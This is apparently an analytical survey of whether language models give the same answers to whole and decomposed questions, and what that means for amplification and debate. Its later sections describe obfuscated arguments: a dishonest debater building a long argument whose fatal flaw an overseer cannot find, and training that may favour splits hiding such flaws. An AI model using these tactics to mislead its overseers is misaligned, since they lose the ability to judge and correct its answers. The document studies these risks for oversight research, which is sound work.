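On most benchmarks, disagreement between the whole and split answers was a better sign of error than the model's response to "Are you sure?" But asking "Are you sure?" did better on CRAG, where GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer whether or not the question was split. Abstaining when either test indicated a possible error worked best on CRAG because the two tests caught different errors.

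The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of errors caught. With the one-call version, GPT-5.1's scores ranged from 0.43 on Mintaka to 0.73 on Bamboogle. Weaker models often score above 0.8, but these scores are misleading. Qwen3 8B got 88% of MuSiQue questions wrong, so always abstaining would have scored 0.94, more than the disagreement rule's 0.91. Even for GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, always abstaining would have scored 0.63, close to the rule's 0.66.

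Repeated sampling is a natural comparison, since it also uses several calls. Madhwal and colleagues first tried a rule that abstains unless at least four of seven direct answers match. On MuSiQue, it caught only 5% of GPT-5.1's errors, compared with 59% for disagreement. But four matches out of seven is an easy requirement to meet. When they varied the required number of matches, repeated sampling had an AUROC of 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, slightly above the disagreement rule's 0.73. Disagreement was still better for the three open-weight models in that test, and much better for Llama 3.3 70B (0.81 against 0.65).

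The rule also needs a good decomposition for each question. The researchers had Qwen2.5 72B write 120 decompositions and judged 103 of them valid. The abstention scores come from the hand-checked decompositions, so they don't show how much faulty ones would hurt performance.

### What a mismatch reveals

If a question has only one right answer, two different answers can't both be right. This alone doesn't make the direct answer the likely culprit. The published rates for GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, with all subquestions in one call, give roughly these counts:

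| | Same answer | Different answers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Direct answer right** | 128 | 24 | 152 |
| **Direct answer wrong** | 55 | 75 | 130 |
| **Total** | 183 | 99 | 282 |

The direct answer was right 70% of the time when the two answers matched and 24% of the time when they differed. Abstaining on all 99 mismatches would raise accuracy on the questions answered from 54% to 70%, but it would discard 24 right answers and leave 55 wrong ones.

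Let $p$ be the accuracy of direct answers, $\alpha$ the chance that the decomposed answer matches a right direct answer, and $\gamma$ the chance that it matches a wrong one. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{same answer}) = \frac{p\alpha}{p\alpha + (1-p)\gamma}.$$

The comparison is informative if $\alpha$ is larger than $\gamma$, as it is in the table, where $\alpha$ is 0.84 and $\gamma$ is 0.42. A model that knows the facts will usually reach the same right answer by either route, but one that is guessing can go wrong in many ways. Madhwal and colleagues explain this by saying that factual knowledge is stable and invented facts are random.

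The argument is weaker for yes-or-no questions, because there is only one way to be wrong. If the direct and decomposed answers are both wrong, they must match. A mismatch therefore means that exactly one is right, but it doesn't show which.

Even on open questions, a mismatch doesn't show which answer to prefer. Across all six benchmarks, Madhwal and colleagues found that only the decomposed answer was right in 15.3% of GPT-5.1's mismatches, and only the direct answer was right in 17.6%. Switching to the decomposed answer whenever the two differed would therefore not have improved accuracy.

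In one mismatch, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked when the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier* was born. Its direct answer was the birthday of Larry Elmore, the correct artist. Its decomposed answer misidentified the artist as Keith Parkinson and gave his birthday instead. In another mismatch, the model had to compare the career home runs of two baseball players. Its direct answer was 142, but it answered the subquestions with 660 and 141 and correctly subtracted them to get 519.

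According to the same breakdown, both answers were wrong in the other 67% of GPT-5.1's mismatches. This share is probably too high. On MuSiQue, the breakdown puts it at 68.5%, but the counts above leave room for only about 50 of 99. With the subquestions in view, GPT-5.1 got one more question right overall, so the decomposed answer must have been right in about 25 mismatches, to go with the 24 in which the direct answer was right. (This assumes that matching answers are right or wrong together.)

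### Questions that fit inside other questions

Bottman and Richardson use operads to describe the comparison of whole and split answers in general terms. An operad is a collection of operations that each take some number of inputs and return one output, with a rule for plugging the output of one operation into an input of another.

Here the operations are questions with blanks. "Who was President at ...?" has one blank, which takes a time. "When did World War II end?" has none. Plugging the second question into the first gives "Who was President when World War II ended?" Plugging that into "Who was ...'s wife?" gives the original question about the First Lady. Combining the President and wife questions first, then inserting the date question, gives the same result, as an operad requires.

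In symbols, $f \circ_i g$ is the question formed by inserting question $g$ into blank $i$ of question $f$. If $f$ has $k$ blanks and $g$ has $m$, the result has $(k - 1) + m$ blanks, because $g$ fills one blank and adds $m$ new ones. The Titanic question starts from "How long was it between ... and ...?", which has two blanks. Inserting the question about the collision leaves $(2 - 1) + 0 = 1$ blank, and then inserting the question about the sinking leaves none.

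So far this involves only questions. A model $M$ adds answers, since anyone can fill the blanks of a question with values and ask the model for the result. For a two-step decomposition, the model is *operadically consistent* if

$$M(q_2 \circ_1 q_1) = M(q_2[M(q_1)]).$$

On the left, the model answers the whole question. On the right, it answers $q_1$, its answer fills the blank in $q_2$, and it then answers $q_2$.

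The full definition covers trees of any size. Each link between two questions can be merged or left split, and each set of choices gives what Bottman and Richardson call a *partial collapse* of the tree. A model is operadically consistent on the tree if its final answer is the same for every partial collapse. Its answers must therefore agree between coarser and finer splits, as well as between each split and the whole question.

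The language of operads mainly helps separate two sources of failure, and doesn't make the test any more accurate. The subquestions may not compose into the original question, which is a problem with the questions, or the answers may not compose, which is a problem with the model.

### Operadic consistency and accuracy

Bottman and colleagues tested the two-step version on twelve models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models. They used 403 to 625 questions from each of four benchmarks, with decompositions written by people. For each question they scored the agreement between the direct and decomposed answers from 0 to 1. They then checked whether the models with higher agreement were also the more accurate ones. The table gives the correlation across models, for this signal and three rivals:

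| Signal | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | DROP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Operadic consistency | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Agreement among ten chains of thought | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Semantic entropy of the same ten | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Model's own estimate that it is right | 0.02 | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.21 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. Its sign is reversed here, so a higher value means less variation. The model's own estimate was available for only nine models.

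Only operadic consistency correlated strongly with accuracy on all four benchmarks. Bottman and colleagues used this correlation to predict a model's accuracy on a benchmark from its agreement rate alone, after fitting a line to the other eleven models. The predictions were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.6 points for ten chains of thought. The largest error was 13.1 points, on DROP.

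Some of this correlation follows from accuracy, since two right answers must match. It also depends on the scoring rule. When another model judged whether answers matched, the correlation ranged from 0.69 on StrategyQA to 0.97 on HotpotQA. Under DROP's official scoring rule, which treats "five" and "5" as different answers, the correlation on DROP fell to 0.37 and was no longer significant. Bottman and colleagues reasonably argue that the official rule partly measures formatting, so a badly chosen rule can hide the correlation.

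A user deciding whether to trust one answer needs a signal that works within a single model. Bottman and colleagues therefore fitted

$$\log \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 S - \beta_3 H,$$

where $C$ is operadic consistency, $S$ the agreement among ten chains of thought and $H$ their semantic entropy. The coefficient $\beta_1$ was 2.24 on MuSiQue and 1.19 on DROP. With the other two signals held fixed, going from complete disagreement to complete agreement thus multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 9 on MuSiQue and 3 on DROP.

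### The comparison with repeated sampling

Operadic consistency takes three calls, one for the whole question and one for each of the two subquestions. Bottman and colleagues compare it with three sampled chains of thought, which they treat as using equal compute. Adding operadic consistency to the three samples raised AUROC, here the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one. The gains ranged from 0.092 on HotpotQA to 0.164 on StrategyQA.

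But the combined method uses six calls, while the samples alone use three. The extra calls took fairly little compute, since each was limited to 64 tokens, compared with 512 for each chain of thought. Still, the gain shows that operadic consistency adds something to repeated sampling, not that it works better for the same amount of compute. It is fairer to compare how well each signal predicts alone. Operadic consistency then did better than agreement among ten chains of thought on all four benchmarks, though semantic entropy did slightly better than operadic consistency on StrategyQA and much better on DROP.

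Repeated sampling had another disadvantage. The researchers graded the short direct answer, which is one of the two answers that operadic consistency compares, but for repeated sampling they compared the chains of thought only with one another. A model can reach the right answer in ten out of ten chains of thought and still get it wrong when told to answer in a few words without explanation. Bottman and colleagues don't check the direct answer against one chain of thought, which would show whether the subquestions matter or whether any more careful second attempt would work as well.

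They also tested two other explanations. One was that operadic consistency might only reflect instability in the decomposed answer. To check this, they kept the first sub-answer fixed, sampled the second ten times, and added the agreement among those samples to the formula. Agreement had no effect or a negative one, and operadic consistency remained a strong predictor. This rules out instability in the second step as the explanation, but the test didn't cover instability in the first step because the first sub-answer never varied.

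Operadic consistency might also be indirectly grading the individual steps. Adding scores from Skywork, a model trained to judge reasoning steps, improved the predictions on two of the four benchmarks but did not replace operadic consistency. However, Skywork learned mainly from mathematics and code, so a grader trained on factual questions might do better.

### Reasoning models

Bottman and colleagues ran a smaller test on five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.6, with about 94 usable questions per model on each of four benchmarks. Here the decomposition came from each reasoning model's own chain of thought. Another model extracted the first explicit subquestion and its answer, then wrote the remaining subquestion with a blank. They discarded chains that couldn't be split this way, typically 5% to 15%.

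Agreement among three samples now explained more of the variation in correctness than operadic consistency (a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.174 against 0.128). Combining the two raised the pseudo-$R^2$ to 0.226, so operadic consistency still improved the prediction. It was a significant predictor on three of the four benchmarks, but not on DROP.

Adding it to three samples improved AUROC by between 0.050 (StrategyQA) and 0.134 (GSM8K). With ten samples the gains were smaller, and on StrategyQA and DROP they could have been zero. A reasoning model that samples several long chains of thought probably already tries different ways of splitting the question, so a supplied split would reveal less.

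The test also makes agreement too easy. The model produced the direct answer, the decomposition, and the second route's first sub-answer in the same chain of thought. If that sub-answer was false, both routes started from the same mistake.

### Why agreement is not proof

Suppose a model has learned that World War II ended in 1944. Asked directly who the US president's wife was when the war ended, it names Eleanor Roosevelt. Asked in steps, it answers 1944, then Franklin Roosevelt, then Eleanor Roosevelt. The two answers agree because they rely on the same false belief. Madhwal and colleagues list this as the first limitation of their method, and their results on the CRAG benchmark show how often it can happen. GPT-5.1 repeated about 60% of its wrong direct answers when the subquestions were in its context.

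Operadic consistency has the same weakness. A program that answers "Paris" to every question is operadically consistent on every tree, since its last sub-answer always matches its direct answer. Consistency is necessary for a model to answer every question correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that any answer is correct. Bottman and colleagues advise against using it as the only training target.

Agreement between the whole and split answers is more convincing when they are unlikely to share a mistake, but both usually come from the same model. Using a different model for the subquestions helps only to the extent that it hasn't learned the same errors. A source that neither answer has used, such as a document, can correct a shared mistake, but asking the same model in more ways can't.

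An answer marked as "agreeing and wrong" does not always reflect a false belief either. Bottman and colleagues give the example of a question about the rainiest place in the state where Sandy High School is. The model answered "Coastal mountains" by both routes, and the expected answer was "the Coast Range". The model apparently knew the answer but worded it too loosely for the scoring rule to accept.

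### Probabilities from newer models

The models in both studies are now old. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions whose answers are probabilities. These can be split with the law of total probability:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z).$$

Suppose a news source that may be careful or careless reports a claim. If a model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that the claim is true if the source is careful, and a 40% chance that it is true if the source is careless, then it should give the claim a probability of $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 75\%$. A direct answer of 60% would contradict its sub-answers.

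Potash asked for each probability in a separate call and measured the gap between direct and decomposed answers in log-odds, the logarithm of $P/(1-P)$. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. To separate noise from lasting disagreement, he asked some of the questions in three wordings. If $\bar r_i$ is the average gap on question $i$ over the three wordings and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between wordings, the persistent gap is

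$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}},$$

or zero if the difference is negative. Subtracting $\sigma^2/3$ removes the noise left in an average of three.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Noise from rewording |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
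| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The direct and decomposed answers of the two best models differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but more of Gemini's gap persisted when the wording changed. Potash concludes that averaging over several attempts would help GLM more than Gemini. However, the uncertainty intervals for the two models' persistent gaps overlap, so those gaps may not really differ.

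The gaps were close to zero when a question supplied every number and only arithmetic remained. They were largest on claims with several linked parts and evidence described in words such as "usually", averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The gaps were no smaller when the reasoning was longer.

As in the other two studies, disagreement was a warning sign. Within every model, larger gaps between the direct and decomposed answers went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash points out that part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. When the gap was large, the direct answer tended to be further from the truth for Gemini, while the decomposed answer tended to be further off for Haiku and DeepSeek.

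Again, agreement between direct and decomposed answers did not guarantee accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the true log-odds by 0.34 on average, four times as much as they differed from its own decomposed answers. Some error was inevitable, because no model could recover an exact probability from a word like "usually".

### Two splits of the same question

Madhwal et al. and Bottman et al. each compare a whole question with one decomposition of it. Neither study measures how often two different decompositions lead to different answers, and that rate is hard to infer from their results. Suppose one decomposed answer matches the direct answer on 65% of questions and another matches it on 60%. Both must match it on at least 25% of questions, so the two decomposed answers agree at least that often. They could agree on as many as 95% if they usually differ from the direct answer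 on the same questions and in the same way. Decomposition dependence, the share of questions on which the two decomposed answers differ, could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 75%.

Bottman and Richardson's definition covers pairs of splits only when they come from merging steps of a single tree. In their First Lady example, all three split versions agreed. A split that follows a different line of reasoning, such as listing the First Ladies of the 1940s with their dates, would need a separate tree.

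*Hi-Q* (2026) describes a system that splits questions and searches for evidence. For each of 1,000 MuSiQue questions, the system generated several alternative first splits, followed each to a final answer, and took a majority vote. Voting improved accuracy only slightly, and the paper concludes that early mistakes in splitting rarely affect the final answer.

A small gain from voting across different splits doesn't show that the choice of split rarely matters. The gain would be small if the splits nearly always led to the same answer, but also if they often led to different answers and the right one rarely won the vote. If one of three splits leads to the right answer and the other two lead to the same wrong answer, the vote picks the wrong answer, even though the first split alone would have given the right one. The share of questions on which the splits led to different answers would distinguish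 these cases.

Potash's questions about linked claims allow a direct comparison of two splits. One split considers whether a linking part of the claim is true, and the other whether one of the sources is reliable. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the resulting probabilities and $r_1$ and $r_2$ their gaps from the direct answer, then

$$r_1 - r_2 = \operatorname{logit} D_2 - \operatorname{logit} D_1,$$

where logit stands for the log-odds. The direct answer cancels out, so the difference between the two splits requires no further calls. Potash's main results pool the two gaps instead of subtracting them. There are only 40 such questions per model, and both splits follow from the same formula, so they differ less than two plans that people might draw up independently for a question like the closure of a maternity ward.

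## What this implies for amplification with language models

Amplification trains a model on answers that an overseer assembles from the model's own answers to subquestions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed the method for tasks that people can neither do well nor judge directly, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Because no one has correct answers to these tasks, the model is trained on the combined answers instead. If the way a question is split changes the combined answer, it also changes what the model learns.

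### The training loop

A human overseer $H$ answers a question with help from a model $X$. $H$ asks a subquestion, a copy of $X$ answers it, and $H$ uses the reply to choose the next one. After a fixed number of subquestions, $H$ answers the original question. Because a person's time is expensive, a second model learns from records of these sessions to imitate $H$, both in choosing subquestions and in combining sub-answers. This imitator and $X$ then produce many question-answer pairs, and $X$ learns to predict each answer from the question alone. The improved $X$ then answers the subquestions, and the cycle repeats.

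At first $X$ answers at random, so the overseer can usefully answer only questions that need no help. $X$ learns to copy those answers. The overseer can then rely on $X$ for simple subquestions and answer slightly harder questions, which $X$ learns in turn. The method works as long as the overseer with several copies of $X$ does better than $X$ alone. Christiano and colleagues note that the advantage can be small, since $X$ can still learn from a team of ten copies that does 10% better than one copy.

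Suppose the overseer splits the First Lady question into its three links and gets "Eleanor Roosevelt", which goes into the training data as the answer to the original question. If the overseer had instead asked in a single step who was President when the war ended, the recorded answer might have been "Bess Truman". After training, $X$ directly gives whichever answer it learned, without any subquestions to show how the answer was reached.

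If $d_H(q)$ is the overseer's split of question $q$, each round trains the model towards

$$X_{\text{new}}(q) = F(X_{\text{old}}, q, d_H(q)),$$

where $F$ is the decomposed answer, as before. If training settles down, the old and new models are the same, and the model's direct answer to $q$ equals its decomposed answer under $d_H$. Successful amplification therefore removes the disagreement between whole and split answers that Madhwal and colleagues used as a warning sign, at least for the overseer's own splits. It doesn't follow that the answers are right, or that they would survive a different split.

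When a question has no answer key, the way it is split also helps determine what counts as a good answer. Christiano and colleagues write that a decomposition can be used to "define the task". In their transit example, the overseer asks about usefulness, costs and risks, and must make value judgements to combine the replies, such as how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones. One subquestion concerns disruption during construction, and an overseer who never asks about it could train a model that gives it no weight.

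### How far a changed sub-answer travels

A small invented tree shows how the effects of splitting can build up. The original question has three subquestions, and each of those has three of its own, for a total of $1 + 3 + 9 = 13$ questions. Suppose that a switch to another way of splitting gives each question an independent 5% chance of a different answer, apart from any effect of changes below it. The chance of at least one change somewhere in the tree is

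$$1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 49\%.$$

This is an upper limit on the chance that the final answer changes, because the final answer can change only if something in the tree does. A change lower in the tree may not affect the final answer. For example, a slightly wrong date for Aristotle doesn't change the answer to whether he used a laptop.

Let $\tau$ be the probability that a changed sub-answer changes the answer directly above it. If $u$ is the chance that each of three sub-answers changes, the answer above them changes with probability

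$$1 - 0.95(1 - \tau u)^3.$$

Applying this formula twice gives the result for the 13-question tree, and applying it indefinitely gives the limit for very deep trees:

| Chance that a change passes up one level | Final answer changes, 13 questions | Final answer changes, very deep tree |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 9% | 11% |
| 50% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 49% | 100% |

Each answer above the bottom level depends on three sub-answers, so when $u$ is small, changes from below alter it with a probability of about $3\tau u$. If $3\tau$ is less than one, changes mostly die out on the way up, and a deep tree is hardly more sensitive than a shallow one. If $3\tau$ is greater than one, depth makes the final answer much less reliable.

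The result also depends on the independence assumption. The chance of at least one change would be only 5% if the changes always happened together, and 65% if they never did. The calculation also assumes that both trees contain matching questions, but two overseers who split a question differently may ask about entirely different things.

### Experiments on training with split questions

The 2018 experiments don't measure the effect of changing the split. Christiano and colleagues trained small transformers on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-coded program as the overseer and one decomposition procedure for each task. In one task, the model receives a shuffled list of 64 items as a rule that sends each item to another, and has to work out where an item ends up after $k$ applications of the rule. The program splits this by halving:

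$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)),$$

with one extra application when the number is odd. When the program asks about a single application, it always gets the correct answer.

Amplification learned all five tasks at most modestly slower than training on the correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the overseer program per task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct examples. This is good evidence that a model can learn from combined answers without an answer key if the overseer splits questions correctly and the basic facts are right. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

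Even if someone did vary the split, these tasks would reveal little about disputed answers. Every valid decomposition of $\sigma^{63}(x)$ has the same correct answer, so two decompositions can lead to different answers only through mistakes. Such mistakes could still be common. Halving reaches a single application after five levels, while removing one application at a time takes 62. But a researcher who got different answers from the two decompositions could look up which was right.

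Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied a related method to a task that people find hard to check. They cut each book into about 200 passages and had a GPT-3 model summarise each one. The model then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary remained. The researchers trained the model on summaries and comparisons that people made at individual points in this tree of summaries. Reading a whole book took people more than 12 hours on average, so training on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

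Wu and colleagues split each book with a fixed algorithm that used a random seed to place the cuts. They used different seeds to get three summaries of each book from each model, and report that the seed produced "significant variation in the summaries". Sampling noise can't explain this variation, because it appeared even when the model always chose its most probable words. This is a rare observation of decomposition dependence on a task close to the intended use of amplification, and it came from a minor change that moved only the boundaries between passages.

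They give no figure for the variation, though, because the extra summaries were meant to make their quality ratings more precise. Two summaries of a novel can also differ without either being wrong, for example when one includes a subplot that the other omits. To compare this variation with the changed answers on factual benchmarks, we would need to know how often the summaries contradicted each other, or how much their ratings differed.

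Splitting books into passages caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. The same loss of context lowered accuracy in factored decomposition. Training didn't necessarily correct such errors, because people judged each summary only against the text the model had received. At higher levels, that text consisted of other summaries, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could earn a good rating.

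People rated full-book summaries significantly lower than the output of any individual step, and the best model's summaries received 6 out of 7 just over 5% of the time. Wu and colleagues didn't train a model to go straight from a book to its summary, the step that would turn combined answers into direct ones. Their study shows that people can supervise parts of a task too long for them to check as a whole, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from the combined result.

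Recent work on training models to split questions mostly relies on reference answers. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026) has a model propose several sets of subproblems for each problem, write several solutions for each set, and receive a reward when the final answer matches the reference. Comparing success rates across the sets would show how much the split matters for each problem. The paper treats the reward as a proxy for correct sub-answers, on the grounds that solutions with more correct sub-answers succeed more often. That may hold on average, but a model can reach the right answer despite a wrong sub-answer, and the reward then reinforces the wrong sub-answer too.

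*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model to write subquestions that help a second model reach the known correct answer, then uses the subquestions to guide a reasoning model's training. In both papers, bad splits are selected against because they lead to answers that don't match the answer key, but amplification has to work where no such correction is available.

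These results are compatible with three views of decomposition dependence. It may be a flaw that better models won't have. The experiments may have tested the wrong kind of question. Or much of the dependence may be desirable, because some ways of splitting a question are better than others.

### Dependence as a fault of weak models

If a question has only one right answer, a model that answers every question correctly will give the same answer under any two valid splits. More accurate models therefore have less room to give answers that vary with the split. Models also increasingly do the splitting themselves. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models can often divide tasks and solve the parts without being given a procedure. If a model can replace a clumsy split with a better one, the overseer's choice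 of split should matter less.

Potash's results with newer models support this optimism, since the direct and decomposed probabilities of the two most consistent models nearly agreed.

Accuracy depends on the questions as well as the model. GPT-5.1's direct answers were 85% accurate on Bamboogle and 54% accurate on MuSiQue. They differed from its one-call decomposed answers on 11% of Bamboogle questions and 35% of MuSiQue questions. Amplification keeps moving towards harder questions as the model improves, because it is meant to produce answers slightly better than the model can already give. A model that answers today's benchmarks consistently may still be inconsistent on the questions in its next round of training.

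Large trees also require very low rates of change. If every change carries through to the final answer, keeping the chance of a different final answer to 5% requires a rate of 0.4% per question in a tree of 13 questions, and about 0.02% in a tree of 220, roughly the size of Wu and colleagues' trees. Better models may reach such rates, or their answers may become less sensitive to small changes lower in the tree, but published results don't show either for large trees.

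Consistency can also improve faster than accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct probabilities were four times as far from the truth as from its own decomposed answers. So although dependence on the decomposition probably shrinks with capability on questions of fixed difficulty, it isn't a reliable measure of whether amplification is producing better answers.

### Questions beyond the reach of a direct answer

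Most experiments on splitting use questions that a model can attempt directly and that have an answer key for scoring. Amplification is meant for questions where a direct attempt fails and nobody has an answer key. Using separate calls lowers GPT-5.1's accuracy on MuSiQue by 8 points, which shows that splitting is a poor substitute for a good direct answer. This result gives little evidence about whether splitting helps when the model can't produce a good direct answer.

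The models in these experiments also had not been trained to split questions or answer subquestions. In amplification, $X$ is trained to answer the subquestions that the overseer asks, and the imitator is trained to split questions and combine the answers. A model trained only on whole questions may answer an isolated subquestion badly for reasons that a few rounds of training would remove.

Splitting a question helps most when the model can't answer it directly, but even then the way it is split seems to matter. In Zhang and colleagues' test with pairs of list entries, GPT-5 scored almost nothing when it read the text directly and far more when it could split the work. Its score also rose as it nested its splits more deeply, though the sample was small. Wu and colleagues' book summaries also varied, and their model couldn't have summarized a whole book directly because it could take in only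 2,048 tokens at a time.

The objection is therefore right about accuracy, because results on benchmark questions don't show whether splitting will beat a direct answer on harder ones. It is weaker about whether answers depend on the split. Without an answer key, a researcher can still measure whether two splits give the same answer, though disagreements are harder to resolve. There is no obvious reason to expect more agreement on questions that are harder, need more steps and have less clear-cut answers.

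### Better splits and how to recognise them

The split that reduces the end of the war to "1945" is worse than the one that keeps the month, so an overseer should want the final answer to change when the second replaces the first. A model whose answer stayed the same under every split might be ignoring its sub-answers, as models often did in the faithfulness tests. On this view, amplification should aim for an overseer who chooses good splits rather than for answers that don't depend on the split.

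Several experiments support this. In Han and Gardent's study, answer scores varied widely with the decomposer. Hints about how to split problems helped GPT-5.2. Wang and colleagues' small model did better with a correct roadmap but worse with one for a different problem. In each case, much of the effect came from splits that were better or worse by a standard the researchers could check.

Some differences between decompositions reflect the weaknesses of a particular model. Both ways of reversing a list are correct, for example, but Khot and colleagues' model was more accurate with one because its steps were easier to carry out. Such a difference still gives the overseer a reason to prefer one decomposition, but that reason may not apply to the next model.

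Recognising the better split is the harder problem. The developers at Ought could tell helpful refinements from harmful ones only by checking against known answers. In Han and Gardent's tests, similarity to a human-written split was a poor guide.

There is some evidence that models can rank splits without an answer key, since the votes of Han and Gardent's four small models roughly matched the quality of the resulting answers. But those questions were short and factual, and it is fairly easy to spot when a split of such a question omits a needed step. For a decision about a maternity ward, two overseers could each find the other's subquestions sensible and still disagree about which considerations should decide it.

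This view explains more of the evidence than the other two, but if it is right, the success of amplification depends on a judgement that people make badly without an answer key. Inspecting some splits also doesn't help, because of how they are built.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano found this problem while studying *debate*, a method related to amplification in which two debaters argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. In a structured debate, a debater supports an answer with several smaller claims. The debate then moves to one of these claims, which the debaters split again, and so on until the judge can settle a single claim directly. The hope was that an honest debater could always steer the debate towards the flaw in a false argument. *Debate update* describes experiments with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often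 build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call these *obfuscated arguments*.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number with no known factors. A primality test quickly shows that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number.

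Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments that depend on a hard search. They were more worried about ordinary physics questions, such as what happens to a floating iceberg. Dishonest arguments about these questions looked much like honest ones, and Barnes and Christiano found no easy way to locate the flaw without examining every step.

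A dishonest debater can follow a general recipe to defend a false answer. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim must be substantial enough to support the answer if people accept it. After many repetitions, the false answer rests on many plausible claims, some of them false, and the debater needn't know which.

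Checking steps at random seldom helps. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is flawed, a judge who checks 50 steps has a 5% chance of finding the flaw. The judge can rarely tell this argument from an honest one of the same length, because nearly all of its steps are correct. The judge could reject every argument this long, but that would also reject the honest ones.

In amplification, an overseer can be misled in the same way even if nobody is dishonest. For example, if a number is the product of two different large primes, exactly one of them is below its square root. An overseer who wants to know whether the number is prime could divide the possible factors below the square root into 1,000 ranges and ask a copy of the model whether each range contains one. The model can't find a factor, so it answers no every time. Although 999 of the 1,000 answers are correct, the overseer wrongly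 concludes that the number is prime. An overseer who instead asks for the result of a primality test gets the right answer.

This matters more if the model helps to choose the subquestions, which Christiano and colleagues expect to happen once $X$ is sophisticated enough. If training rewards answers that look well supported, it may favour splits that make flaws harder to find. Barnes and Christiano conclude that the problem may limit both amplification and debate to arguments short enough to check, or robust enough to remain correct despite a few flaws.

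### A formal condition for robust splits

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, turn this idea of robustness into a mathematical condition. In their version of debate, one debater, the *prover*, answers a yes-or-no question and splits the supporting argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true. The prover then picks one subclaim to split further, and the process repeats until human judgement settles the last one.

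In each round, the prover earns a reward by predicting the direction of an inconsistency in the estimator's probabilities, such as a claim rated less likely than its subclaims imply. In the example with 1,000 ranges, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor and also give a probability of 100% that exactly one range contains a factor. These probabilities are compatible, and they imply that the number is certainly not prime. The estimator can therefore reject the argument without locating its flaw, because the prover could win only by naming a range where 99.9% is clearly wrong, which it can't do without finding the factor.

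The same tactic could defeat a correct argument. If the number really is prime, a dishonest estimator can give exactly the same probabilities. Each is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the prover gains very little by pointing to any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. Let $z$ be the true answers to the subclaims, $z'$ a possibly mistaken set of answers, and $C$ the rule that combines them. A split is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

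$$P\bigl(C(z') \ne C(z)\bigr) \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

however the mistakes are related to one another.

For example, suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies must be wrong to overturn the majority. If each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, and exactly a quarter of them are wrong every time, the conclusion is certain to be wrong. The probability of error has grown from 25% to 100%, so $\rho = 4$. A claim that requires all of its $q$ subclaims to be true has $\rho = q$, because the mistakes can happen on different occasions and any one of them makes the claim wrong. For the 1,000 ranges, $\rho = 1{,}000$.

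Like $3\tau$ in the tree calculation, the stability number $\rho$ limits how much errors can grow from one level to the next. It also limits decomposition dependence. Suppose two valid splits are both $\rho$-stable, their sub-answers are wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the overseer combines them correctly. Then each final answer is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, so the two differ with probability at most $2\rho\varepsilon$. With $\rho = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that bound is 8%. The limit weakens quickly with depth, since after three levels a 1% error rate at the bottom allows up to $4^3 \times 1\% = 64\%$ at the top.

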